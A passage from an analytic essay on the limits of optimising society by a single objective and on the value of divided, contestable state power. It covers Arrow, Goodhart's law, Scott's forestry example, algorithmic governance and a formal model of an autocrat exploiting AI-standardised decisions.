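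The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, and in 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty extends well beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. If such a rule places one option above another whenever every voter does, and ranks each pair of options only by how people rank that pair, it must always copy the ranking of one particular voter.

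Majorities don't cycle if everyone judges the options by how close they are to a preferred point on a single left-right scale. The councillors could also produce a ranking by scoring each building out of ten and adding up the scores, but they would have to assume that Ana's seven means the same as Ben's. Cycles therefore show that the voters' preferences may not contain an objective for society, so somebody has to choose the method that will create one. They don't prove that a society can't have an objective.

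Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, find the same pattern in one person's preferences. An applicant may judge universities on several criteria and find that most favour Princeton over Stanford, most favour Stanford over Yale, and most favour Yale over Princeton. Kloumann and Tygert doubt that such preferences are irrational. But if she would pay a few dollars for each swap to a university she prefers, three swaps would leave her with her original university and less money, which is a good reason to reconsider her preferences.

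### Choosing anyway

Legislators must either pass a new law or keep the old one, so a critic can argue that their choice reveals a ranking of values, whatever their philosophical views. A ministry that rebuilds one dangerous junction but refuses to pay for the next has put a monetary value on a life, even if it would never admit it.

Chang's theory gives a reason to doubt this. Under the standard model, if Alice takes the pie instead of the sorbet, she ranks the pie at least as high and will also take the pie with cream over the sorbet. Goodman replies that if the desserts are on a par, she may take the sorbet next time without making a mistake. He applies this to AI, where designers train programs to maximise a numerical reward. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed that machines should learn what people value by watching what they choose. If people partly create their reasons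 when they choose, as Chang thinks, there may be no complete ranking for the machine to discover.

Goodman also argues that AI cannot and should not resolve hard choices, because resolving them requires an agent who can commit to one option. This argument is less secure, because a program could list the options that are on a par and leave people to choose, or it could pick one at random. Whether a random pick would count as resolving the choice depends on Chang's view of the will, which many philosophers don't share.

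The critic can also make the point formally, since any choice maximises something. Kloumann and Tygert define a function that assigns 1 to whatever actually happens and 0 to everything else. The function is useless, because nobody could have consulted it before knowing the choice. Laufer and colleagues draw the lesson for public debate that an analyst can make any decision come out as optimal by narrowing the options and adjusting the objective. Changing "maximise" to "minimise" even turns the worst option into the optimal one. A minister's claim that a policy is optimal therefore gives voters no reason to favour it unless they know what the policy maximises and what the alternatives were.

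A much better version of the objection is that inconsistent choices kill people. Suppose a transport ministry spends £10 million for each life it saves on the railways and £1 million for each life it saves on the roads. Moving £10 million from rail to road would lose one life and save ten. Officials who find it distasteful to put a monetary value on a life may never notice the difference. Pluralists should accept this argument and can do so without giving up their own, because the ministry is comparing lives only with other lives, and not with a different value such as liberty.

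*Multi-objective optimisation* involves the same concession systematically. It scores every option on several objectives and keeps only the Pareto-efficient ones, meaning those for which no other option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

| Policy | Harmless defendants jailed per year | Crimes committed on bail per year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 80 |
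| C | 120 | 90 |

Policy C is worse than both A and B on both counts, so the service should drop it. To choose between A and B, it has to decide how bad a needless detention is compared with a crime. If one needless detention counts as much as w crimes, the total harm is 100w + 50 under A and 60w + 80 under B, so A is better only if w is less than 0.75. A computer can calculate this threshold, but it can't determine whether detaining a harmless person is worse than three-quarters of a crime. Kloumann and Tygert say that choosing among the remaining options raises the same question of fairness again.

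Still, the method can eliminate many policies. If 1,000 policies receive independent random scores on each objective, on average about 7 remain with two objectives, 29 with three and 157 with five. The method therefore helps most when there are few objectives, which is seldom the case in a criminal justice system.

Kloumann and Tygert would rely more on boundaries than on objectives. A doctor, who has no single health score to maximise, tries to bring blood pressure, triglycerides and insulin into normal ranges, and which she puts first depends on the patient. They suggest that lawmakers should likewise prohibit harms as they appear and let trusted judges settle conflicts case by case. Somebody still has to draw the boundaries, and Kloumann and Tygert concede that the approach may fail if too many people push against the boundaries.

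### Mercy and equality as numbers

Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, describes an "optimizing mindset" among computer scientists and economists that leads them to treat ethics as predicting and maximising the satisfaction of preferences. One of his examples is also bail, which Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein treat as essentially a prediction of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend. Tasioulas objects that this leaves out how serious the charge is and what detention would do to the accused's dependants. If several decisions are reasonable in the same case, some of the disagreement between judges that Kahneman and his colleagues call noise may be harmless.

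Tasioulas also lists mercy among the values that nobody has a right to, which makes it hard to put in a formula. If a sentencing program took two years off for every first offender with a sick child, such offenders could soon demand the reduction, and it would arguably no longer be mercy. But a man who gets ten years because he drew the stricter judge has a real complaint. He accepts that courts must balance such complaints against judges' freedom, and sees no guarantee that one balance is best.

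Different measures of equality can conflict with each other. Goodman considers a program that recommends job applicants and has to treat two groups fairly, and cites a proof by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that several natural conditions of fairness are generally incompatible. Suppose, as a simpler example, that 100 people apply from each group, and 50 are suitable in the first group but only 20 in the second. The program recommends 80 per cent of the suitable people in each group, and 80 per cent of the people it recommends from each group are suitable. It therefore recommends 40 suitable and 10 unsuitable people from the first group, and 16 suitable and 4 unsuitable people from the second. An unsuitable applicant has a 20 per cent chance of being recommended in the first group (10 out of 50) but a 5 per cent chance in the second (4 out of 80). Unless its predictions are perfect, no program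 can equalise all three rates when the proportion of suitable applicants differs between the groups.

Goodman infers that the definitions of fairness are on a par. That doesn't follow from the arithmetic alone, because one definition might matter more than the others. But the designer has to choose between them, and no data on the applicants will settle that choice.

When reasons don't settle a choice, Chang advises committing to one option. A student torn between law and music can do this for herself, but a president who chooses the 14-day detention law commits millions of people, many of whom would have preferred the other law. Parity doesn't settle who should make such a decision, and the president could even use it to argue that his way of governing is no worse than the rest. Parity also applies to choices about desserts and libraries as much as to choices about prisons. So if the argument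 from conflicting values succeeds, it shows that no single objective is the correct one for a society, but it doesn't explain why an optimised secret police is so much more frightening than an optimised parks department.

### What nobody at the centre knows

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that even if everyone agreed on the objective, a central planner would still lack the facts. Much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places. One shipper knows that a steamer is about to sail half empty, and one foreman knows which machine is idle. Nobody has all of this knowledge, and much of it is out of date before anyone could report it. Hayek thought that prices let people adjust without having it all. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and people all over the world use less of it without knowing why the price rose. In a later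 work that Carissimo and Korecki cite, he added that competition reveals facts that nobody could have predicted, because these facts depend on what people freely decide to do.

Hayek's argument is mainly about who should do the calculating. He believed that markets would use resources better than planners would, and many planners would have agreed that an economy should be judged by how well it uses resources.

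The political scientist James Scott studied what happens when officials go ahead anyway. His *Seeing Like a State* (1998) begins with German forestry. In the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony set out to get the largest steady yield of timber from the state's woods. They counted and measured the trees, tabulated how much wood a standard tree would give at each age, and then remade the forests to match their tables. They cleared the underbrush and planted Norway spruce of a single age in straight rows. Local peasants lost the grazing, food and medicines they had taken from the old woods, none of which appeared in the tables.

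The scheme did very well by its own standard for about a lifetime. The first spruces drew on soil that the old mixed forest had built up. The trees grew noticeably worse after the second planting, and one estimate that Scott quotes puts the loss of production at 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations. Storms and insects also did more damage where every tree was the same. Foresters eventually hung nesting boxes for birds and bred ants to replace creatures that had once lived in the forest without help.

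Carissimo and Korecki use the term *object limit* for this kind of failure, in which the optimiser works on a model that leaves out things that matter. Some of these are outside the model's boundary, as the fungi and insects were, and others happen after the period it covers. Carissimo and Korecki add that such failures can occur even if the world is entirely computable. The calculation has to stop after some number of steps, and for some systems the only way to learn what happens next is to run them further. A model of the spruce forest that stopped after 80 years would have supported planting more spruce.

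### When a measure becomes a target

Optimising can also change what the optimiser is measuring, which Carissimo and Korecki call the *process limit*. Its best-known form is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who warned in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control.

Suppose a school has 10 hours a week to divide between ordinary teaching and practice tests. An hour of teaching adds 3 points to what the pupils learn and 3 points to their exam score. An hour of practice tests adds 1 point of learning and 5 points of score. While nobody cares much about the scores, no school gives practice tests. A school that teaches for all 10 hours gets 30 points of learning and a score of 30, and one that wastes 4 of them gets 18 of each, so the score measures learning exactly. Then the ministry announces that it will close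 the schools with the lowest scores. A school that switches from 10 hours of teaching to 10 hours of practice tests raises its score from 30 to 50, while learning falls from 30 to 10.

Carissimo and Korecki discuss the SAT, an exam that American universities use in admissions. Students respond by studying the test's format or by cheating, and those whose parents can pay for tutors gain an advantage, so the exam begins to select for wealth as well as ability.

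Measures can mislead an optimiser even when nobody responds to them. Suppose ten job-training schemes each have a true value of 50, and an evaluation measures each with a typical error of 10 points. The highest score will be about 65 on average. With 10,000 such schemes, it will be about 89, although the true value of each is still 50. The more schemes an official compares, the more the highest score tends to overstate the scheme's value. Laufer and colleagues report the same problem in finance, where the standard method of choosing an optimal portfolio puts too much money into the assets whose returns analysts have most overestimated. Investors who tried it often did worse than those who divided their money equally.

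A measure may also have been a poor stand-in for the goal from the start. Laufer and colleagues describe a study of a program that American health services used to choose patients for extra help. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But Black patients had long had less access to care, so less was spent on them than on other patients who were just as ill, and the program recommended too few of them.

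### Robots in a maze

In Carissimo and Korecki's scheme, the remaining *objective limit* concerns the choice of goal. Part of it is the moral problem of choosing one goal for people who want different things. They also discuss a problem of knowledge, which is that optimising directly for even the right goal can fail to achieve it. If engineers reward a walking robot for distance, it may learn to fall on its face, because that gets it further than standing still. It would do better to practise bending its legs, even though that gains no distance at first.

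Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested this with simulated robots that had to cross a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, using six sensors for the distance to nearby walls and four for the direction of the goal. An evolutionary program tested the robots and bred new networks from those that scored highest. In one version, a robot's score depended on the straight-line distance between the goal and where it finished. In another, robots scored for novelty, measured by how far they finished from where others had ended up. A third version assigned scores at random.

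The harder of the two mazes had dead ends that led towards the goal, so a successful robot had to spend some time going the wrong way. Each method had 40 runs of up to 250,000 tests. The search for the goal solved the maze in 3 runs, random scoring in 4, and the search for novelty in 39. In the easier maze, the searches for novelty and for the goal both succeeded every time, averaging about 18,000 and 56,000 tests respectively. In a companion paper, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley argue that the more ambitious an objective is, the less people learn from apparent progress towards it. The history of the vacuum tube offers some support. Its developers were not trying to build a computer, but the first electronic computers needed thousands of tubes.

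The experiment is weak evidence about societies. A robot that hits a wall does no harm, whereas a failed farm policy can starve people. The harder maze took roughly 35,000 trials, and no country can test that many constitutions. The result also depended on the maze being enclosed. When the experimenters opened part of the outer wall, so that robots could wander off into empty space, the search for novelty succeeded in 5 runs out of 100 and the search for the goal in 2, which is not a significant difference. Societies, too, can try a great many new arrangements that lead to nothing useful. The experimenters also knew where the goal was, and stopped each run when a robot reached it.

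The robot result supports a modest policy of funding some research and some local experiments that serve no stated goal. It does not show that objectives themselves are the problem. Scoring the robots by the length of the remaining path, instead of by straight-line distance, would have removed the false trails, although a designer would already need to know the maze to do this.

### Whether better data would help

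In 1967 Oskar Lange, a socialist economist who had argued against Hayek's side in the 1930s, wrote that a computer could solve the planner's equations in less than a second. Computers have since become far more powerful, but Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that processing power has grown more slowly than data, and data more slowly than the complexity of networked societies. Whether this is true probably depends on the domain; it seems more plausible for a national economy than for a city's water supply.

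Better data would correct some of the failures. A forester can now measure the soil, and a health service can train its program on illness instead of cost. Better data helps less with schools that respond to a target, and even less with facts that don't exist until people act, such as what ideas a shopkeeper will have when a rival opens across the street. But forecasters may learn to predict some of these responses too. A single objective is therefore risky given what planners know now, but the argument from limited knowledge may weaken as they learn more.

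It is also hard to reconcile with the fear of state power. To answer Hayek's objection, a government would need the same information a secret police wants: what each household buys, where people go and whom they meet.

Scott attributed the worst disasters to unchecked state power as well as ignorance. The German foresters and the Soviet planners who collectivised agriculture both worked from crude models, but the foresters mostly lost timber, while collectivisation led to a famine that killed millions. Scott thought a tragedy on that scale required officials with tidy categories and great confidence in their own science, a state willing to use all its force to carry out the plan, and a population too weak to resist it.

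## Concentrated state power

Two of the conditions that Scott listed, a state willing to use all its force and a population too weak to resist, would be dangerous even if the officials knew everything. Many constitutions guard against them by dividing power among bodies that can obstruct one another, which makes government slower. In 1920 President Woodrow Wilson dismissed Frank Myers, a postmaster in Oregon, without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 law required. The Supreme Court held the law invalid in *Myers v. United States* (1926). Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in dissent that the founders had separated powers "not to promote efficiency but to preclude the exercise of arbitrary power."

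The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar view of efficiency in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Congress had let either of its houses overrule the Attorney General when he allowed a deportable immigrant to stay, and the House of Representatives had used this power against Jagdish Chadha. The Court accepted that such vetoes might be useful but struck them down, observing that convenience and efficiency are "not the primary objectives—or the hallmarks—of democratic government." Yet the veto was also a way for Congress to check the executive, and Congress had put 295 such provisions into 196 laws between 1932 and 1975. By requiring a slower procedure, the ruling protected Chadha from a single house of Congress, but it also removed one of Congress's checks on federal agencies.

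People who favour dividing power even when this makes government less efficient give three reasons. Bad rulers may inherit whatever good rulers build. Unchecked power may wrong the people under it even if nobody abuses it. And officials who argue and delay may be part of what makes a government liberal.

### Whoever comes next

James Madison warned in 1787 that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm", in No. 10 of *The Federalist*, the essays he wrote with Alexander Hamilton and John Jay to defend the proposed American constitution. Sunstein's *The Separation of Powers Is a They, Not an It* (2025) takes as its starting point No. 47, in which Madison called the accumulation of all powers in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny", even if voters had chosen those hands. In No. 51, Madison proposed giving the officials of each branch the means and a personal motive to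 resist the others. Popper later generalised Madison's concern about bad rulers. He thought political philosophers should ask how to arrange institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage, instead of asking, as they had, who should rule.

The argument from *capture*, the takeover of a system by people its builders never meant it to serve, has three premises. Machinery for coercing people usually outlasts the rulers who build it. Those rulers can't be sure who will succeed them. And whatever makes the machinery effective for a good ruler, such as complete records or an obedient staff, also makes it effective for a bad one. The builders should therefore judge the machinery partly by what the worst plausible successor could do with it.

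In the 1930s Dutch officials kept one of the most complete population registers in Europe, which recorded each resident's religion for ordinary administrative purposes. After the invasion of 1940 the German occupiers used it to find Jews, a use its designers had plainly not planned for. The occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, compared with about a quarter of those in France. Historians disagree about how much of the difference the register explains, since the two occupations also differed in other ways.

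Dividing power limits what a successor can do, because he then needs several bodies to agree. In American criminal law, as Sunstein describes it, Congress can make something a crime, but the executive decides separately whether to prosecute. A court then decides whether to convict. Suppose each of these three bodies lets through 30 per cent of abusive proposals and 90 per cent of proper ones. If they judge independently, only 2.7 per cent of the abusive proposals get past all three, but about 27 per cent of the proper ones are blocked too.

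If one party controls all three bodies and they make the same decisions, 30 per cent of the abuses get through. The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in 2006 that the branches of the American government check each other mainly when different parties control them.

An agency's independence also depends on whether the president can dismiss its head. Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not protect the heads of agencies with executive power from dismissal by the president. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent. It probably covers agencies whose powers include bringing cases in federal court and issuing binding regulations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. A commissioner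 whom the president can dismiss at will is no longer a check on him. The majority also relied on the separation of powers, and defenders of the ruling point out that voters elect the president and not the commissioners. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the decision gives the president "unbridled authority", according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

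### A kind master

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that freedom requires more than an absence of interference. He thinks a slave whose kind master never interferes with her is still unfree, because she can do as she likes only while he is content to let her, and she has every reason to flatter him and watch his moods. Pettit calls this *domination*: being subject to a power that can interfere at will, even if it does not. A government that could jail anyone it chose would dominate all its citizens, including those it never jailed, and this would be true even if no bad successor ever took over.

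Pettit doesn't conclude that government should be weak. On his view, a tax is not domination if the people who pay it share control over the government that imposes it and can contest its decisions. A state too weak to enforce labour law may leave a worker at the mercy of her employer, which is also domination.

*Checks, Not Balances*, an article in the Texas Law Review, interprets the American constitution in a similar way. Critics in the 1780s complained that the constitution mixed legislative, executive and judicial powers. In the article's reconstruction, its supporters replied that nobody could define the three kinds of power precisely, and that it mattered more whether each branch could stop another from acting alone. On this reading, a branch's ability to check the others matters whether or not the branch ever uses it, so a low number of presidential vetoes would not be a reason to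 abolish the veto.

Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think the ordinary idea of freedom already explains what is wrong with the slave's position. They argue that she is in danger because her master may change his mind, and that if there were no chance of that, she would have lost much less than Pettit says. Thomas Simpson objected in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that no constitution can end domination, because enough people acting together could always overthrow the constitution. For example, the law could not help a citizen if the army, the police and the judges all conspired against her.

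Simpson is right that nobody can remove the possibility, but it can be more or less remote. A president who needs the cooperation of 100,000 people to jail his critics has less power over them than one who needs ten. If domination comes in degrees, we have a reason to keep that number high and to worry about any technology that lowers it. But this answer depends on how hard it is to abuse power, so it moves Pettit closer to the critics who focused on risk.

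### Officials who talk back

In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), the law professor Michael Livermore discusses Albania's announced plan to end corruption by having an AI avatar award all government supply contracts, which are worth more than a billion dollars a year. Better design might solve bias and errors in such systems, but Livermore also worries about losing the resistance of human officials, which would happen even if the system worked perfectly. In a liberal state, officials argue with each other, object to orders and slow down decisions they oppose, and he thinks this protects people from hasty and tyrannical uses of power.

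He proposes two terms. In an *algocracy*, algorithms support public administration within institutions where people still argue and resist. In an *algoarchy*, those places of resistance are gone, and a few people at the top exercise authority unimpeded. Requiring a human to approve every decision doesn't prevent algoarchy if the humans are isolated workers in cubicles clicking "approve".

Economists usually treat an official's failure to carry out her superiors' wishes as a defect to correct. Livermore holds that even an elected government should meet resistance from its own staff. A caseworker who decides disability claims can respond to what a claimant tells her about his life, and a prosecutor can respond when a community comes to think a penalty is too harsh. An algorithm, he writes, "will always salute sharply and carry out its orders".

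The weakness of this argument is that officials can also abuse their discretion. A caseworker who can make an exception for a deserving claimant can also turn away people she dislikes. Livermore distinguishes an official who steers a contract to a relative from one whose contracts help to bring a new community into politics, but a firm that made the best bid and lost may see little difference. The officials who slow things down are also unelected.

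The contestation argument also defends more inefficiency than the arguments from capture and domination do. Those two are reasons to keep bodies that can stop a ruler, but such bodies could work quickly. Contestation is a reason to keep some of the arguing and delay as well. Many of the officials Livermore has in mind cause friction but are not checks, since their superiors can overrule or dismiss them.

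### A benevolent dictator

In *All Watched Over* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks that some hopes for AI amount to wanting a ruler who makes no factual mistakes, wants only what is good for her subjects, and can't be removed. He cites a passage in which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggests very tentatively that AI systems might one day distribute resources among people according to what the systems judge worth rewarding. Barak thinks such an "AI parent" looks rather close to a benevolent dictator.

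The capture argument applies to the imaginary ruler only when she dies, and not at all if she is immortal or is a machine that nobody can steal or alter. It is much stronger against real rulers, because their subjects can't verify that they are benevolent. A ruler who was only pretending to be benevolent would behave like one who was, until it was safe to stop. James Wilson told the American constitutional convention, in words the Court quoted in *Chadha*, that the only check within a single legislative house was "the inadequate one, of the virtue & good sense of those who compose it."

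The objection from domination survives the test completely, because Pettit grants from the start that the master may be kind. The dictator could meet the objection by letting a court overrule her, but then she would no longer be a dictator. The objection can still be outweighed. If she would save a million lives a year that a divided government would lose, someone who thinks domination is wrong has to say how wrong it is, and many people would choose to save the lives.

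The case for contestation only partly holds against a ruler who makes no errors, since she has no need for officials who catch mistakes. But if liberty, mercy and safety have no single correct ranking, even she can't know the right balance between them. Her subjects could then fairly ask for a share in choosing the balance, although this argument is close to Pettit's complaint.

Someone who cares only about results should therefore put most weight on the argument from capture, and should accept that it would not count against giving power to a perfect ruler whom everybody could identify and who would never change. Barak also relies on this argument when he credits 250 years of American success to checks and balances rather than to saintly or brilliant presidents. That history is weak evidence by itself, because the country also had vast natural resources and weak neighbours, and its checks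 coexisted with slavery for more than seventy years.

### What an autocrat would inherit

In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) turns the capture argument into a formal model. In the model, a government under pressure to cut costs lets AI help decide benefit claims, permits and similar matters. The AI's answers are uncertain and hard for officials to defend in court, so the government adds thresholds, standard reasons and records, which together mark each proposed action as "pass" or "flag". Peterson calls the boundary between the two the *alignment surface*. The public gets cheaper and more consistent decisions, and overseers get records that make plain breaches of the law easy to spot.

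An autocrat who later wins office inherits the same system. Because the law is unclear about many actions, he can keep revising an order until the system accepts it. In an older agency, he would have had to persuade many officials to bend the rules in the same direction and give consistent reasons, and any of them might have leaked the plan.

Many attempts to weaken the restraints on an autocrat can give him a good chance of at least one success, even if each attempt is unlikely to work. Suppose one draft order in a thousand would pass, weaken some restraint and stay in force long enough to matter. If he can try 10 drafts at each of 20 points in the administration, he has an 18 per cent chance of at least one success. At 200 points, his chance is 86 per cent. Courts that halved the chance of a bad order staying in force would reduce this to 63 per cent. A rule that allowed only one draft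 at each of the 200 points would, without the courts' help, reduce it to 18 per cent.

Peterson also lets the autocrat break the law openly. Let x be the share of official decisions that go through the system, and s how standardised its judgements are, from 0 to 1. If F₀ is the chance that open lawbreaking succeeds, his chance of escaping the constraints on him by either route is

F = 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−μ), where μ = μ₀ + ηxs.

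Here e^(−μ) is the chance that the lawful-looking route fails, μ₀ is the weakness that exists without the system, and η is larger when safeguards are poorer. Standardising decisions lowers F₀, because auditors can spot violations more easily. It also raises μ, because a draft that passes once will probably pass again elsewhere. Suppose μ₀ = 0, η = 1 and F₀ = 0.5e^(−4s).

| Decisions going through the system | F with no standardisation | Lowest F | F with full standardisation |
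|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 50% | 15% (at s = 0.59) | 19% |
| 80 per cent | 50% | 33% (at s = 0.27) | 55% |

The first steps towards standardisation make the country safer in both the smaller and the larger system. In the larger one, the benefit runs out sooner, and full standardisation is worse than none. A government may have trouble stopping at the best point, because people have to review the system's uncertain cases. If they can review 5 per cent of all official decisions, a system that handles 20 per cent of decisions can send them one case in four, but one that handles 80 per cent can send only one in sixteen. So the government has to standardise more as the system expands. A later democratic government that sees the danger may undo only part of the work, because rebuilding a large system is expensive.

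No data support the model, and its result follows from the assumption that standard rules are easier to exploit. Clearer rules could also shrink the grey area, and Peterson acknowledges that the danger may disappear if this happens fast enough. He makes some testable predictions. For example, he predicts that after a change of government, officials will push through more contested but procedurally correct actions in agencies where AI handles more of the work and insiders can try drafts repeatedly.

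### Leaders who died in office

Evidence about rulers in general is better, although researchers can't assign constitutions at random. Leaders often lose office because the economy is doing badly, so comparing growth before and after an ordinary change of leader is misleading. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided this problem in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005) by studying 57 leaders since the Second World War who died in office from natural causes or accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. After autocrats died, growth changed by more than chance would explain, as in China after Mao and in Mozambique after Samora Machel's plane crashed, but they found no such effect in democracies. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changes annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points.

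This supports the view that constraints narrow the range of outcomes. It doesn't show that autocrats are worse for growth on average, and some were very good for it. But a country that removes its checks on power can't ensure that it gets a leader like Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew, whom admirers of strong government often cite. Such leaders may be hard to identify even in hindsight. When William Easterly and Steven Pennings tried in 2020 to estimate how much individual leaders had contributed to growth, their estimates were so noisy that only a small minority of leaders stood out as clearly good or bad.

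A wide range of outcomes matters more because extra growth under one ruler does little for the people whom another has killed. The evidence on repression is therefore more important here. Christian Davenport and David Armstrong (2004), in *Democracy and the Violation of Human Rights*, compared 147 countries from 1976 to 1996. Among the less democratic countries, somewhat more democracy made no visible difference to how often the state tortured or killed people. Above a threshold, more democracy was associated with steadily less of both.

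Davenport then examined the parts of democracy separately in *State Repression and the Domestic Democratic Peace* (2007), which covers 137 countries over the same years. Elections and competition for votes were linked to less repression more reliably than formal limits on the executive were, and violent conflict weakened the protection. This weakens the case for relying mainly on separated powers and fits better with Popper, who cared most about being able to remove a government. But elections and limits on the executive are hard to separate in practice, because a ruler who controls the courts and the police can also decide how fair the next election will be.

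Dividing power could still leave people worse off if it slowed growth enough, but democracy doesn't seem to do serious economic harm. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, 2019) examined 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Because countries often become democratic after an economic slump, it compared each new democracy with countries that had similar recent growth but did not democratise. After about 25 years, democratisation had raised income per head by about 20 per cent, or 0.7 per cent a year. But the study classes each country as simply democratic or not, so a parliamentary system with few vetoes counts the same as an American one with many. Its results are evidence for elections and civil liberties together, and provide little evidence about the value of adding another veto.

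### Energy in the executive

Hamilton, who helped Madison defend the separation of powers, also wrote in *Federalist* No. 70 that "Energy in the executive is a leading character in the definition of good government." A single president can act quickly and keep secrets, and a country under attack needs both. Hamilton added that dividing the executive makes it less accountable, because members of a council can blame one another and voters can't tell who is at fault. Voters have the same difficulty when the government fails to act and the president blames Congress while Congress blames the courts.

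In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that legislatures and courts lack the information and speed to control a modern executive, and that in emergencies such as the September 11 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis they mostly give it the power it asks for. They think presidents still stay within limits because they need votes, allies and public trust. Posner and Vermeule call exaggerated fear of dictatorship "tyrannophobia", and observe that rich, established democracies have hardly ever become dictatorships.

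Davenport's results give Posner and Vermeule some support, because elections seemed to have more effect than formal constraints. Their argument is weakest where those political limits depend on legal ones. A president who can prosecute editors and disqualify rivals needs public trust less. Dictatorship may also be rare in rich democracies partly because of the legal checks that Posner and Vermeule think have stopped working.

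Other critics accept that a state needs limits but think America has too many. Francis Fukuyama, in *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014), calls the country a "vetocracy", in which organised groups have so many chances to block a decision that the government can't act for the public as a whole. If a project needs ten approvals and has a 95 per cent chance of getting each, it has only a 60 per cent chance of getting them all.

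American lawyers tend to add procedures to government agencies to make the agencies legitimate and to keep private interests from capturing them. In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), Nicholas Bagley doubts that the procedures achieve either aim and argues that they can help private interests instead. A chemical company can afford to comment on every draft rule and sue over every omission, while the people who live near its factory usually can't. The comments and lawsuits also cause delay, which favours whoever benefits from the status quo.

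*Abundance* (2025), by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, describes the results. Californians voted in 2008 to fund a railway that was supposed to connect Los Angeles and San Francisco by 2020, but it is still unfinished. Neighbours use planning and environmental rules to stop new homes, which protects the value of their houses and raises rents for people who arrive later. These rules favour existing residents, though nobody designed them to, because existing residents live close enough to attend the hearings.

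Checks have protected much worse things than house prices. In 1922 the House of Representatives passed a bill to make lynching a federal crime, but southern senators killed it with a filibuster. Congress didn't pass such a law until 2022. The delay left people exposed to the kind of arbitrary violence that worries Pettit, though it came from mobs and from local officials who let them act. Sunstein concedes a similar point about his two layers. If the executive is lazy, corrupt or beholden to private groups, its freedom not to enforce a law may do more harm than good, and on one conception of liberty, people who breathe dirty air because an agency did nothing are less free.

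Slow government could make capture more likely if voters frustrated by poor services become more willing to elect someone who promises to remove the obstacles. Peterson treats the chance of an autocratic successor as fixed. Suppose that a government using the larger system in the table stops at the safest level of standardisation, and that its poor services leave a 20 per cent chance of an autocrat winning. The overall risk is 20 per cent of 33 per cent, or 6.6 per cent. If full standardisation improved services enough to halve the chance of an autocrat winning, the overall risk would fall to 10 per cent of 55 per cent, or 5.5 per cent, although an autocrat who did win would be more dangerous. Nobody knows whether better services affect voters this much, but defenders of friction can't assume that they have no effect.

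### Fast services and slow arrests

Many of these critics want government to build homes and railways faster, but few want it to jail people more quickly. That suggests a compromise in which the state keeps its checks on coercion and reduces procedural delays everywhere else. In 2020, for example, the American government bought Covid vaccines before the trials had finished so that factories could start work early, but the Food and Drug Administration kept its power to refuse them. It authorised the first one that December, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. When a motorway bridge collapsed in Philadelphia in June 2023, Pennsylvania's governor suspended the usual contracting rules, and traffic was moving again in 12 days.

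A check on coercion can also be quick. American federal judges have been able to approve search warrants by telephone since 1977. The police wait minutes instead of hours, and the judge can still say no. The faster process adds little risk of capture or domination, provided that the judge has time to read the request and the government can't punish her for refusing. But easier-to-get warrants may mean more searches, since the trouble of getting one used to discourage the police from asking.

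Services and coercion are harder to separate than the vaccine example suggests. A railway needs land, and the state takes it by force from owners who won't sell. A benefits office can leave a family without food by stopping a payment. The Dutch population register was used for routine administration before it became a tool for deportation. An official who wants to speed up a system therefore has to ask what else the faster system could do and for whom.

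In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, the political scientist Henry Farrell distinguishes two kinds of reform by whom they make government responsive to. He argues that DOGE, the cost-cutting project that Elon Musk led under President Trump in 2025, rested on the assumptions that officials should respond mainly to the people at the top and that AI could overcome officials' resistance. Other reformers, on the left and the centre-right, want to free officials from excessive rules so that they can respond to the public. Both kinds of reform cut red tape and might use some of the same tools. But DOGE's kind takes discretion away from officials who might say no to a ruler, and the other kind gives them more.

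Peterson makes a more technical distinction between records that let outsiders see what the government did, which make abuse harder, and standard pass-or-flag judgements that insiders can test repeatedly, which make it easier. A government could therefore keep full records while limiting how many drafts a minister's office may submit for review, assigning the review to a body the minister doesn't control, and funding courts well enough to reverse a bad order within days. These measures need not delay pensions or building permits much. But they would cost money, and a government in a hurry to modernise has little reason to spend it on restraining a successor who might abuse power.

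## Soldiers and officials who can refuse orders

A minister whose order to arrest an editor has passed every review still needs people to carry it out. Somebody has to make the arrest, guard the jail and disperse the crowd that gathers outside. All of these people can refuse without relying on a court or a constitution.

Some writers conclude that no government should automate coercion completely, even if machines would do it better. They reason that rulers have always needed many people to coerce the rest, that these people sometimes refuse, and that sufficiently capable machines could replace them all. A ruler who had such machines would escape the one check that works without an institution behind it. (A single soldier is hardly a check, since his officers can replace him within the hour. A whole army that won't move is one, because it stops the ruler without his consent.)

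### Arendt on power and violence

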